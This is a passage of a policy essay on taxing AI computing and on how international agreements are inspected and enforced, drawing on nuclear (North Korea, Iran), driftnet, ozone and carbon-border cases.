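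Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) expects the sponsors to reintroduce their proposals in the new Congress, when Wyden will chair the Senate's tax committee. The law firm thinks a separate data-center tax is unlikely to pass, but that Congress could attach one to a bill it has to pass, such as the renewal of highway spending, which needs more than $100 billion in new revenue. Akin cites a count in which voters sided against data centers in 52 of 53 local ballot measures. Voters' opposition is mostly about electricity bills and neighborhoods, so it favors taxes on buildings and power over taxes on frontier training.

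Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers have started arguing over which tax to levy before saying what it is for. The table supports their complaint, since hardly any members of Congress who want an AI tax are trying to slow the development of dangerous models.

### What critics say an AI tax would cost

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes Republican senator Mike Rounds as saying that if you tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* also argues that a US tax would move investment abroad and do little to slow AI worldwide, because developers already look for data-center sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

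The reply is that a tax can follow the customer instead of the building. Many governments already charge VAT on foreign software and cloud services and make the seller collect it, as Faivre and Cen note. A company that moved its servers to Brazil would still owe American tax on its American sales. This works for the revenue taxes. It does not work for training, which has no customers while it is going on and can happen anywhere with enough chips and power. The relocation argument is therefore strongest against the tax that safety advocates would want most. (Charges at the border can help, but they are a matter for the countries that stay outside an agreement.)

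Companies can also avoid a token tax by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and running it on their own machines. *Position* calls this a core problem and suggests registers of advanced chips and monitors inside them, which would require much of the same enforcement system as a pause. Casar's bill makes the company that runs the model pay if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. Officials would have to learn why the company installed the software, and only the company could tell them, which is close to the worst case in the Danish data.

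A tax on sales of advanced chips would cover AI models that people run on their own hardware, and officials could collect it from the few companies that sell those chips. The tax would miss small models that run on ordinary laptops. This would lose some revenue, but the most dangerous models need far more hardware than a laptop.

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), accepts that a tax on computing would slow automation but argues that it would do great harm. Drug companies, weather forecasters and banks all use computing to make something else, and a well-known result in economics, due to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, is that governments should tax final goods rather than inputs. A tax on an input leads the producers that buy it to use too little of it. Albrecht adds that computing may benefit people other than its buyers and sellers, in which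 case the right policy would be a subsidy.

*Position* avoids this objection by exempting business customers, but the exemption defeats the purpose for anyone worried about jobs, because companies replace workers by buying AI for their own use. Casar taxes those sales, so the objection applies. The better reply is that the Diamond–Mirrlees result assumes no harm to outsiders. If an input does such harm, as leaded gasoline did, taxing it makes the economy more efficient. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI does outsiders more harm than good, which tax theory can't settle.

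The size of the loss depends heavily on the tax rate. If companies cut their use of computing by about 1 percent when its price rises by 1 percent, then, leaving out effects on outsiders, a 3 percent tax destroys about 1.5 cents of value for each dollar it raises, a 10 percent tax about 5 cents, and a 100 percent tax 39 cents. So the critics exaggerate the damage from the taxes now before Congress. They are right that a tax high enough to restrain AI would destroy a lot of value, but a ban that cut computing by the same amount would destroy at least as much and raise no revenue.

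ITIF also disputes the fiscal case. It calculates that labor's share of national income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years. This is a fair answer to the claim that automation has already eroded the tax base. But the historical trend is weak evidence about a technology that could replace workers much faster than earlier ones, which is the situation Casar's rising rate is meant to address.

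### When a government hands the tax back

A government that is obliged by treaty to tax AI may want its own companies to keep the money. Suppose a company spends its whole $10 billion budget on computing, and its government then imposes the 100 percent tax that the treaty requires. The company can now buy only $5 billion of computing. If the government also gives it a $10 billion grant, the company has $20 billion to spend, so it can buy $10 billion of computing as before and pay $10 billion in tax. The treasury gets its grant back, and the tax statistics show that the company paid in full.

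Fiscal cushioning can usually be less obvious than this. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments were cutting the electricity bills of some large data centers by up to half if they used Chinese chips. American states waive sales tax on servers. Waiving a 6 percent tax on $100 million of servers saves their owner $6 million, enough to offset a 3 percent federal tax on $200 million of receipts. Both policies would offset an AI tax, though neither was a response to one. Moreno's bill would tax away the full value of any state or local incentive, which would make cushioning by those governments pointless, but only in the United States.

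Contracts can unintentionally reduce the burden of a tax on the company that pays it. When the US government pays a contractor for its costs plus a fee, procurement rules generally count taxes other than income taxes as an allowable cost. If a company trained a model for the Pentagon under such a contract, it would pay the tax to the Treasury and the Defense Department would reimburse it.

Some refunds do not weaken a tax's incentive. Since 1992 Sweden has charged the operators of large boilers for the nitrogen oxides they emit and returned nearly all the money in proportion to the energy each plant produces. A plant that emits less than average per unit of energy gets back more than it pays, and emissions per unit of energy have fallen by about half. The charge still discourages pollution because a plant's refund does not grow with its emissions. A treaty taxing AI computing would therefore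 have to ban refunds that rise with the amount of computing, but could permit others. Even a fixed grant could undermine the tax if the recipient is short of cash and would spend it on chips.

The global minimum tax on large multinationals shows how hard it is to write such a rule. Governments agreed in 2021 that these companies should pay at least 15 percent in every country, and a government's minimum tax doesn't count under the rules if it gives companies benefits linked to that tax. But certain refundable tax credits count as income for the company rather than as a tax cut. Suppose a company with $100 million of profit pays $15 million in tax and then receives such a credit of $10 million. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the company's rate would fall to 5 percent and other rules would take back the full $10 million. Because it counts as income, the rate is $15 million out of $110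 million, or 13.6 percent, and the company owes only $1.5 million more, so its government has legally returned most of the tax.

### A state's own laboratory

A tax does almost nothing to restrain a government's own AI program. If a state laboratory owes $1 billion, the treasury can raise the laboratory's budget by $1 billion and get the money back as tax. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem in socialist economies, which he called the soft budget constraint. State firms ignored prices because they knew the government would cover their losses.

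A tax could still work inside a government if the finance ministry refused to raise the laboratory's budget to cover it, because the managers would then have to cut back like any other taxpayer. Finance ministries do this with ordinary programs, but a government that thinks it is in a race is unlikely to let a tight budget slow it down. A limit on the number of chips or operations does not have this weakness, because giving the laboratory more money does not raise the limit.

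A tax designed only for private companies would leave a gap that matters most for military programs, which are already the hardest to inspect under a pause. It would also give governments a reason to move work into state laboratories or under state contracts, so the tax could cover less and less of the frontier.

### What inspectors of a tax treaty would have to see

To check compliance with a tax treaty, inspectors would need to know each company's total taxable computing, which requires chip registers, electricity meter readings, cloud records and some estimate of in-house use. They would also need each company's tax assessment, proof of payment, and a record of whatever the government gave back through grants, cheap loans, discounted power and land, or generous contracts.

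More than 100 jurisdictions automatically send each other details of foreigners' bank accounts to help enforce taxes. These exchanges covered over 130 million accounts in 2023. Both governments in such an exchange want to catch tax evaders, but under an AI treaty, the government that supplies the records may itself be cheating, possibly with its companies' help.

The record on subsidies is more discouraging. World Trade Organization members must report their subsidies regularly, but in recent rounds many have reported late or not at all. A national budget is easier to inspect than a secret laboratory, but subsidies can also come from state banks, cities and publicly owned power companies, so no inspector could track them all.

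Rental prices offer a partial check on whether a country is offsetting its own tax on computing. If a country claims to tax computing at 100 percent, renting a chip there should cost far more than renting the same chip in an untaxed country. Inspectors could compare published prices or pose as customers, without entering any building. A price that was too low would show that money was being returned somehow, even if inspectors could not find out how. Price checks would not detect subsidies for computing that a company never rents out, which includes most frontier training.

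The remaining option is to count chips instead of tracking money. If a country's computing kept growing as fast as it did before the tax, either the rate was too low or the government was offsetting the tax. But inspectors who can count a country's chips accurately enough to detect this could enforce a limit on chips directly.

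## Punishing a government that breaks an agreement

If inspectors show that a government has cheated, only other governments can punish it. They often have reason not to, because most penalties also harm the countries that impose them.

### Who can punish a state

The UN Security Council has the broadest legal powers. It can order all UN members to stop trading with a country or freeze its assets, and it can authorize war. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto it. In practice, the Council can't punish any of those five or a country that one of them protects.

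Governments can also impose sanctions without the Council, alone or as a group. Researchers disagree about how often this works. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 204 cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and judged about a third at least partly successful, rising to about half when the goal was a modest change of policy. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes reported in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Both counts probably miss many cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough.

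Governments can also respond to a serious treaty violation by suspending their own obligations, which international law allows. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sending it data on American nuclear forces and revoked its inspectors' visas, but offered to resume if Russia did. Russia didn't, and the treaty expired three years later. This response is easy to carry out and the threat of it is credible, but it only hurts a government that valued the other side's restraint.

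The UN Charter permits force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, although governments have used it without either. Force has a mixed record against nuclear programs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret program, which inspectors uncovered ten years later. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it.

### North Korea

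North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They soon found that its declaration about plutonium was false. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board declared North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which only called on the country to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

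In 1994 North Korea unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and studied an attack on the reactor. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and its artillery could reach Seoul. In October the two governments instead made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and the promise of two power reactors. A government that had broken its agreement received aid, but the freeze lasted eight years.

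The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty the next day. The IAEA's board again reported the country to the Council, which did nothing. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously imposed its first broad sanctions on the country, more than 13 years after the board had found the breach.

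North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017, when the UN Security Council banned most of its exports. Its recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent the following year, but it kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

### Iran

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States and the European Union added their own sanctions on Iran's banks and oil, which hurt far more because Iran depended on oil exports.

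In July 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of it, in return for relief from sanctions. Under an unusual penalty clause known as snapback, any party to the deal could complain to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Iran's allies on the Council could not block the penalty.

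President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied with it, and restored American sanctions. The United States faced no penalty. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to help firms trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction. Iran responded to the American breach by exceeding the deal's limits one by one from July 2019, saying that it could reverse each step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the roughly 90 percent usually needed for weapons.

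The last two years have been much more violent. The dates for 2025 in this table, apart from the return of sanctions, come from an IAEA report that an Iranian news site printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its obligations |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States bombs three on 22 June |
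| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 27 September 2025 | UN sanctions return after Britain, France and Germany trigger snapback |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran cancels the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel start a second war, killing Iran's supreme leader |
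| April–June 2026 | A ceasefire and then a preliminary agreement, which soon unravels |
| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 |
| 17 September 2026 | Russia and China veto monitoring of the UN sanctions |

The sanctions stayed in place after the September veto, which blocked a draft resolution to keep an expert panel monitoring them. The vote was 11 in favor and two against (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Russia considers the snapback itself illegal. The penalty took effect automatically, but two of the largest countries that would have to apply it deny that it exists.

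The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended the inspections that showed what Iran had. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They have not entered the bombed sites since, and cannot say where 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent is. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA assumes is enough to make a bomb. Nobody outside Iran can check Trump's claim that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the program.

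Iran says that its enemies use inspections to prepare attacks, and military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran's deputy foreign minister said that the IAEA probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked (The New Arab, *Third US aircraft carrier arrives, Iran says tankers hit mines*). This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman described, although Iran had obstructed the investigation of undeclared sites for years before anyone bombed the country.

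As of early December 2026 there was no settlement. Iran refuses to admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war ends for good and the United States meets its conditions. The US Navy is blockading Iranian ports, though CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* cites an estimate that about $1 billion worth of oil has got past. Trump says he no longer needs a deal and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense". Other governments may notice that the United States attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, but has not attacked North Korea since it built one.

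### The ban on large driftnets

Trade threats have worked much better in fishing. In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan caught squid in the North Pacific with driftnets, mesh curtains up to about 50 km long left hanging overnight. The nets also killed dolphins, turtles, seabirds and salmon from American rivers. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by the end of 1992. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, and this one set no penalties.

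The United States supplied the penalties for breaking the moratorium on high-seas driftnets. Under the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act of 1992, the US government must name any country whose vessels fish the high seas with driftnets longer than 2.5 km. If 90 days of talks don't end the practice, the president must ban imports of that country's fish and sport-fishing equipment. If this fails too, the president may extend the ban to other goods. The Asian fleets largely stopped using these nets by the moratorium's deadline.

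Italian boats kept using the nets in the Mediterranean, and the Clinton administration was reluctant to start a trade dispute with an ally. Animal-welfare groups sued, and in 1996 a US court ordered the government to name Italy. Within months Italy promised to help its fishermen change their equipment. Many fishermen kept the nets, so the United States named Italy again in 1999. The European Union banned driftnets of any length for tuna and swordfish from 2002.

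The groups could win in court because the law required the government to take specific action. An older law, the Pelly Amendment of 1971, merely allows the president to ban imports from countries that undermine conservation agreements. In its first thirty years, presidents used it to ban imports only once, when Taiwan failed to stop trade in tiger and rhinoceros parts.

The driftnet threat also had advantages that have little to do with its legal wording. Patrol ships and aircraft could see the nets, and squid fishermen could switch to hooks. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sold far more to the United States than their driftnet fleets earned. American salmon fishermen wanted the ban, so enforcing it was popular at home. And no government thought its survival depended on driftnets. Long driftnets are still common in the Indian Ocean, where Iran is one of the main users. The United States already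 blocks nearly all trade with Iran, so it has no fish imports left to threaten.

### What studies of treaties have found

The driftnet case was a success, but a broader comparison suggests that such successes are unusual. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and pooled the results of 82. Only one of the six policy areas, trade and finance, showed consistent benefits. The other five were the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters and security.

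The Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarizes a comparison of four treaty features that negotiators can choose. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed a potential to make treaties more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not.

These results support Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, but Downs and colleagues also give a reason for caution. Governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Compliance that came from the members' intentions would then be wrongly attributed to the penalties. The finding on oversight also doesn't show that inspections are unnecessary. They may achieve little by themselves, but a breach must be found before anyone can punish it.

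Other problems could make treaties look worse than they are. Studies often compare members with non-members. This is impossible when every country has joined, as with the Montreal Protocol, and misleading when a treaty changes what non-members do. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over time, which hid improvements in how governments behaved. A study that classifies agreements by their text would also miss penalties in another country's law, such as the American driftnet act. The Global Strategy Lab itself says that the evidence needs to be better and broader.

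### Penalties in tax agreements

Sanctions reduce the trade of the country that imposes them, but some tax penalties bring it revenue. Under the 15 percent global minimum tax, if a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, the company's home government can collect the missing $10 million. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country has then given up revenue without helping the company. No vote is needed, and each government has a reason to collect.

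American law uses a similar threat to find hidden bank accounts. Foreign banks that don't report their American customers lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. More than 100 governments have made agreements that help their banks comply. The United States has not joined the main international exchange of bank data, which it helped inspire, and no other country can threaten American banks in the same way.

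The global minimum tax met the same difficulty, that a penalty which costs nothing to impose can still become expensive if the target retaliates. Trump rejected the tax in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. That June the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the main rules.

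Trade agreements usually match the penalty to the harm. If a country loses a dispute at the World Trade Organization and ignores the ruling, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods by an equivalent amount. The United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges since 2017, and since December 2019 there have been too few of them to hear a case. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing it.

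### Automatic and voted penalties

A small penalty that is almost certain can deter more than a large one that governments have to vote for. As with fines for firms, the deterrent value of a penalty is its size times the chance that it is imposed. A sanction of 100 that the Security Council has a 10 percent chance of approving has a deterrent value of 10, while an automatic charge of 15 with a 90 percent chance of being collected has a value of 13.5. Neither would deter a government that would gain 50 by breaking the agreement.

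There is good evidence that the default response to a violation matters. The snapback clause restored UN sanctions on Iran when a new resolution would certainly have been vetoed, and the driftnet act forced a reluctant administration to act against Italy. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that villages that successfully share pastures or irrigation water for generations usually start with small fines and raise them for repeat offenders.

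The euro area's budget rules show, however, that automatic penalties can go unused. Countries that run excessive deficits can face fines of around 0.2 percent of their yearly output. Governments let France and Germany off in 2003, and in 2011 they changed the procedure so that a fine proposed by the European Commission would take effect unless a large majority voted against it. But an official still had to start the procedure, and nobody wanted to when Spain and Portugal broke the rules in 2016, so the Commission proposed fines of zero.

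Automatic penalties also need a breach that everyone can recognize, such as a net longer than 2.5 km. If the breach is disputed, each side will accuse the other of invoking the penalty unfairly, as Russia did over snapback. A small penalty won't deter a government that expects an enormous advantage from cheating.

Members could avoid some of these problems by paying a deposit in advance and getting it back as long as they comply, as the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed in 2009. Punishing a cheater then only requires keeping its deposit. But the deposit has to be at least as large as what a member would gain by cheating, and the members have to agree on who holds it.

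### Penalties for breaking an AI agreement

Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment as penalties. They say the coalition should disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Members could also lose the benefits of joining, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

An executive council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement. The council could fairly easily punish a third country, but neither the United States nor China would vote to punish itself. Their main penalty against each other would be to resume training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two agreed to stop without binding anyone else, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. A coalition would therefore have to act much faster than the Security Council,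 which took 13 years to impose broad sanctions on North Korea. Chip controls could help by limiting future purchases, but a country could keep running the chips it already has.

The threat of force is more controversial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI, starting with cyberattacks and possibly extending to attacks on data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

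Large data centers are easier targets than a store of uranium. They can't move, and a government cut off from new chips would need years to replace them. Force is therefore most useful before a dangerous model exists. Afterwards, a government could keep the model's weights on a disk in a bunker, and an attack might only end the inspections, as in Iran.

Critics at RAND, a research organization, objected that rivals would struggle to judge when a project had become dangerous enough to attack, and that a strike could start a wider war. The risk of a wider war is the strongest objection when the target has nuclear weapons. The United States backed away from attacking North Korea in 1994, even though the main danger then was conventional artillery. China or the United States would be much less likely to believe a threat to bomb its data centers, and the threat would be terrifying if it were believed.

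Chips that need regular licenses to keep running would provide a more moderate automatic penalty. If a government broke the agreement, the coalition could stop renewing the licenses, without a vote on sanctions or an attack. Hardly any chips have such a mechanism today, and a determined government might disable it. The United States and China would also have to trust each other not to withhold licenses during an unrelated dispute.

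## Countries that stay outside

A country that never joins an agreement does not break a promise by ignoring it, so the members have no violation to punish. It can still undo much of what they achieve. If ten countries ban a chemical, an eleventh can make it and sell it to the rest of the world. If the ten tax steel, steelmakers can move to the eleventh country and ship the metal back. The members can respond by making it less profitable to stay outside or by paying the outsider to join.

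### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and fund

About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, on the day it opened for signature in September 1987. By 2009 it had become the first treaty ratified by every member of the United Nations.

CFCs are easy to make, so the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol expected producers to move to countries outside the treaty. Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members. Non-members were exempt if they could show that they were obeying the treaty's limits. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so the first to join knew that most of their competitors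 would also be bound.

Restrictions on trade with non-members put more pressure on countries to join as a treaty grows. Suppose a country saves 10 by ignoring the treaty's limits but would lose 20 if it could not trade with anyone. If members make up a quarter of its trade, it loses only 5 by staying out, so it does. Once they make up more than half, it would lose more than it saves, so it is better off joining. Barrett found that treaties without such restrictions tend to stay small, and he credits the restrictions with turning the problem into one of coordination.

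South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 without money from the treaty's fund. China and India refused to join without financial help. They used few CFCs at the time but expected to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and they argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to fix it. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

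The trade rules and the money arrived within a few years of each other, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Getting countries to give up CFCs was also easy, because DuPont and other producers were already developing substitutes and the switch turned out to be cheap.

The trade rules did not cover goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Negotiators considered banning these goods, but the members dropped the idea in 1993 as impractical, since a customs officer cannot tell from a finished board whether it was cleaned with CFCs. A ban on goods designed with a forbidden AI model would have the same problem, because an officer cannot tell from a car whether an engineer used the model to design it.

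Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not end leakage either. Rich countries stopped making CFCs in 1996, while developing countries could continue until 2010. Smugglers carried them from developing countries to rich ones, and in mid-1990s Miami, CFCs were reportedly second only to drugs among smuggled goods. The illegal CFC-11 emissions that air measurements revealed in 2018 also came from a member country.

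### Nuclear suppliers

Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rely on a different weakness of outsiders, their need to buy equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or specialized equipment to non-nuclear states unless inspectors can monitor its use. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which met in London in 1975 and agreed on what to sell and under what conditions. The group included France, which did not join the treaty until 1992. It now has 48 members.

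Suppliers of nuclear technology have brought some countries into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by making membership a condition of sale. In the early 1970s, South Korea was exploring a weapons program and also wanted a Canadian power reactor. Canada insisted that South Korea ratify the treaty first, which it did in April 1975. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea has left. For most countries that joined, security guarantees and pressure from allies probably mattered more than the wish to buy reactors.

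Supplier controls failed to stop determined buyers. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan bought parts from many small firms, often parts that export rules did not yet cover. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan took more than a decade to become able to build a bomb, so the controls mainly delayed it.

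Export controls on countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty also weakened when a large supplier wanted an exception. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at the urging of the United States, allowed its members to sell reactors and fuel to India. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its weapons and did not join the treaty. It still received many of the benefits of membership, which must have displeased countries that had given up weapons to get them.

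### Leakage under a carbon price

For a tax, economists measure the damage that outsiders do with the leakage rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside ÷ fall in emissions inside

When a group of countries cuts emissions, emissions elsewhere can rise as a result, which is called carbon leakage. A 2014 review by Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion of 25 studies, most of them simulations, found an average leakage rate of 14 percent, or 14 million tons of added emissions elsewhere for every 100 million tons cut. With a border adjustment, the average was 6 percent.

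A border adjustment does not eliminate leakage. The charge on imports discourages companies from moving production abroad, but it does not prevent leakage through fuel prices. When the taxing countries burn less coal and oil, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more.

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism has applied to imports since 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, cement, fertilizers, aluminum, electricity and hydrogen, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. An importer needs one certificate for each ton of carbon dioxide that a foreign plant emitted to make the goods. The certificate price follows the EU's own carbon market. It was about €75 in each of the first two quarters of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*.

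Importers have not yet paid anything under the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September that year to buy and hand in those for 2026 (SteelOrbis, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The first bills will be small because European producers still receive most of their allowances free and importers get a matching discount.

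Britain's own border charge, which starts on 1 January 2027, shows the size of that discount most clearly. SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026) gives an average carbon price of £58.15 per ton of emissions but an illustrative charge on steel imports of £9.69. The charge on a ton of hot-rolled steel with the default emissions of 3.468 tons would be about £34, compared with £202 at the full price.

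The EU scheme also gives other governments a reason to tax carbon. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, so a government that introduces one collects money that would otherwise go to the EU. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and Britain among those that count. Refunds, exemptions and free allowances reduce the deduction, and an independent certifier has to confirm the payment. These rules guard against fiscal cushioning, at least where someone can measure a plant's emissions. It is hard to tell how many of these governments introduced carbon prices because of the EU, since several had begun earlier.

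Companies found ways to avoid the EU's carbon border charge before anyone had paid it. The charge applies mostly to raw materials, so a foreign firm can avoid it by making its steel into a simple part before exporting it. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*, this would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. Online sellers would also owe the charge on every covered item, however cheap, to prevent anyone from avoiding it by splitting a shipment into small parcels. The governments and Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally (Shah and Meijer, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*).

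The agreement also tries to prevent "resource shuffling". Suppose a foreign company owns a clean steel plant and a dirty one, and sells Europe steel from both. It can lower its bill without cutting its emissions by sending Europe only the clean steel and selling the rest at home.

### Climate clubs

The EU's charge affects only goods sold to Europe, and most of a country's emissions come from goods and services it doesn't export, such as electricity for homes. The economist William Nordhaus therefore proposed a blunter penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon went into them.

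Nordhaus modeled a climate club whose members agree on a target carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Each of the model's 15 regions joins only if it gains by doing so. Without a tariff, the club fell apart and the regions cut emissions little more than they would have alone. With a target price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly all of them. With a target of $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in everyone.

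A simpler calculation shows why higher prices are so much harder to support. Suppose a country sells $400 billion of goods a year to the club, and its exporters bear the whole tariff. If its cost of cutting emissions rises steadily with each further ton, doubling the carbon price doubles the amount it cuts and also the average cost per ton, so the total cost quadruples:

| Carbon price | Yearly cost of joining | Smallest tariff that makes joining worthwhile |
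|---|---|---|
| $25 a ton | $3 billion | 0.75% |
| $50 a ton | $12 billion | 3% |
| $100 a ton | $48 billion | 12% |

A club works partly because its members lose little by imposing the penalty. They collect the tariff, and a small one can improve their terms of trade. But Nordhaus's model leaves out retaliation, and he acknowledged that such tariffs would require changes to international trade law. A tariff can be large enough to make a country give up some tax revenue or slow its commercial AI industry, but no tariff could match what a government might expect to gain from decisive military superiority through AI.

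### One price or many quotas

Before a club can penalize anyone, its members have to agree on what they will do. Weitzman argued in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014) that one common price is easier to negotiate than a separate quota for each country. A country that asks for a looser quota gets all the benefit while the others make the cuts. But if it asks for a lower common price, the others will also cut less, and their extra emissions will harm it.

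The earlier example of ten identical countries, each of which gains 10 from every unit of pollution avoided and pays q²/8 to avoid q units, shows how strong this effect can be. If everyone else has accepted a quota of 400 units, a country does best with a quota of only 40, which gives it 36,200 instead of 20,000. Under a common price p, each country cuts 4p units and gets:

400p − 2p²

Each country's payoff is highest at p = 100, where every country cuts 400 units and gets 20,000, the same as under full cooperation. Each country therefore votes for that price out of self-interest. If the countries differ, one that gains half as much from each unit cut wants a price of 50 and one that gains 50% more wants 150, but they disagree about only one number and could settle it by majority vote.

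Agreeing on the price does not make any country join. A country that stayed out while the other nine did what was best for them would get 32,600. Weitzman's argument supports a tax over national quotas more strongly than over a moratorium, because a pause on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP also sets one number for everyone.

### The shipping charge

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has come closest to a worldwide carbon price. Any national charge would suffer serious leakage, because shipowners can register in another country, and more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage is already registered in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. IMO rules avoid this because ports can enforce them on every ship that calls, whatever its flag.

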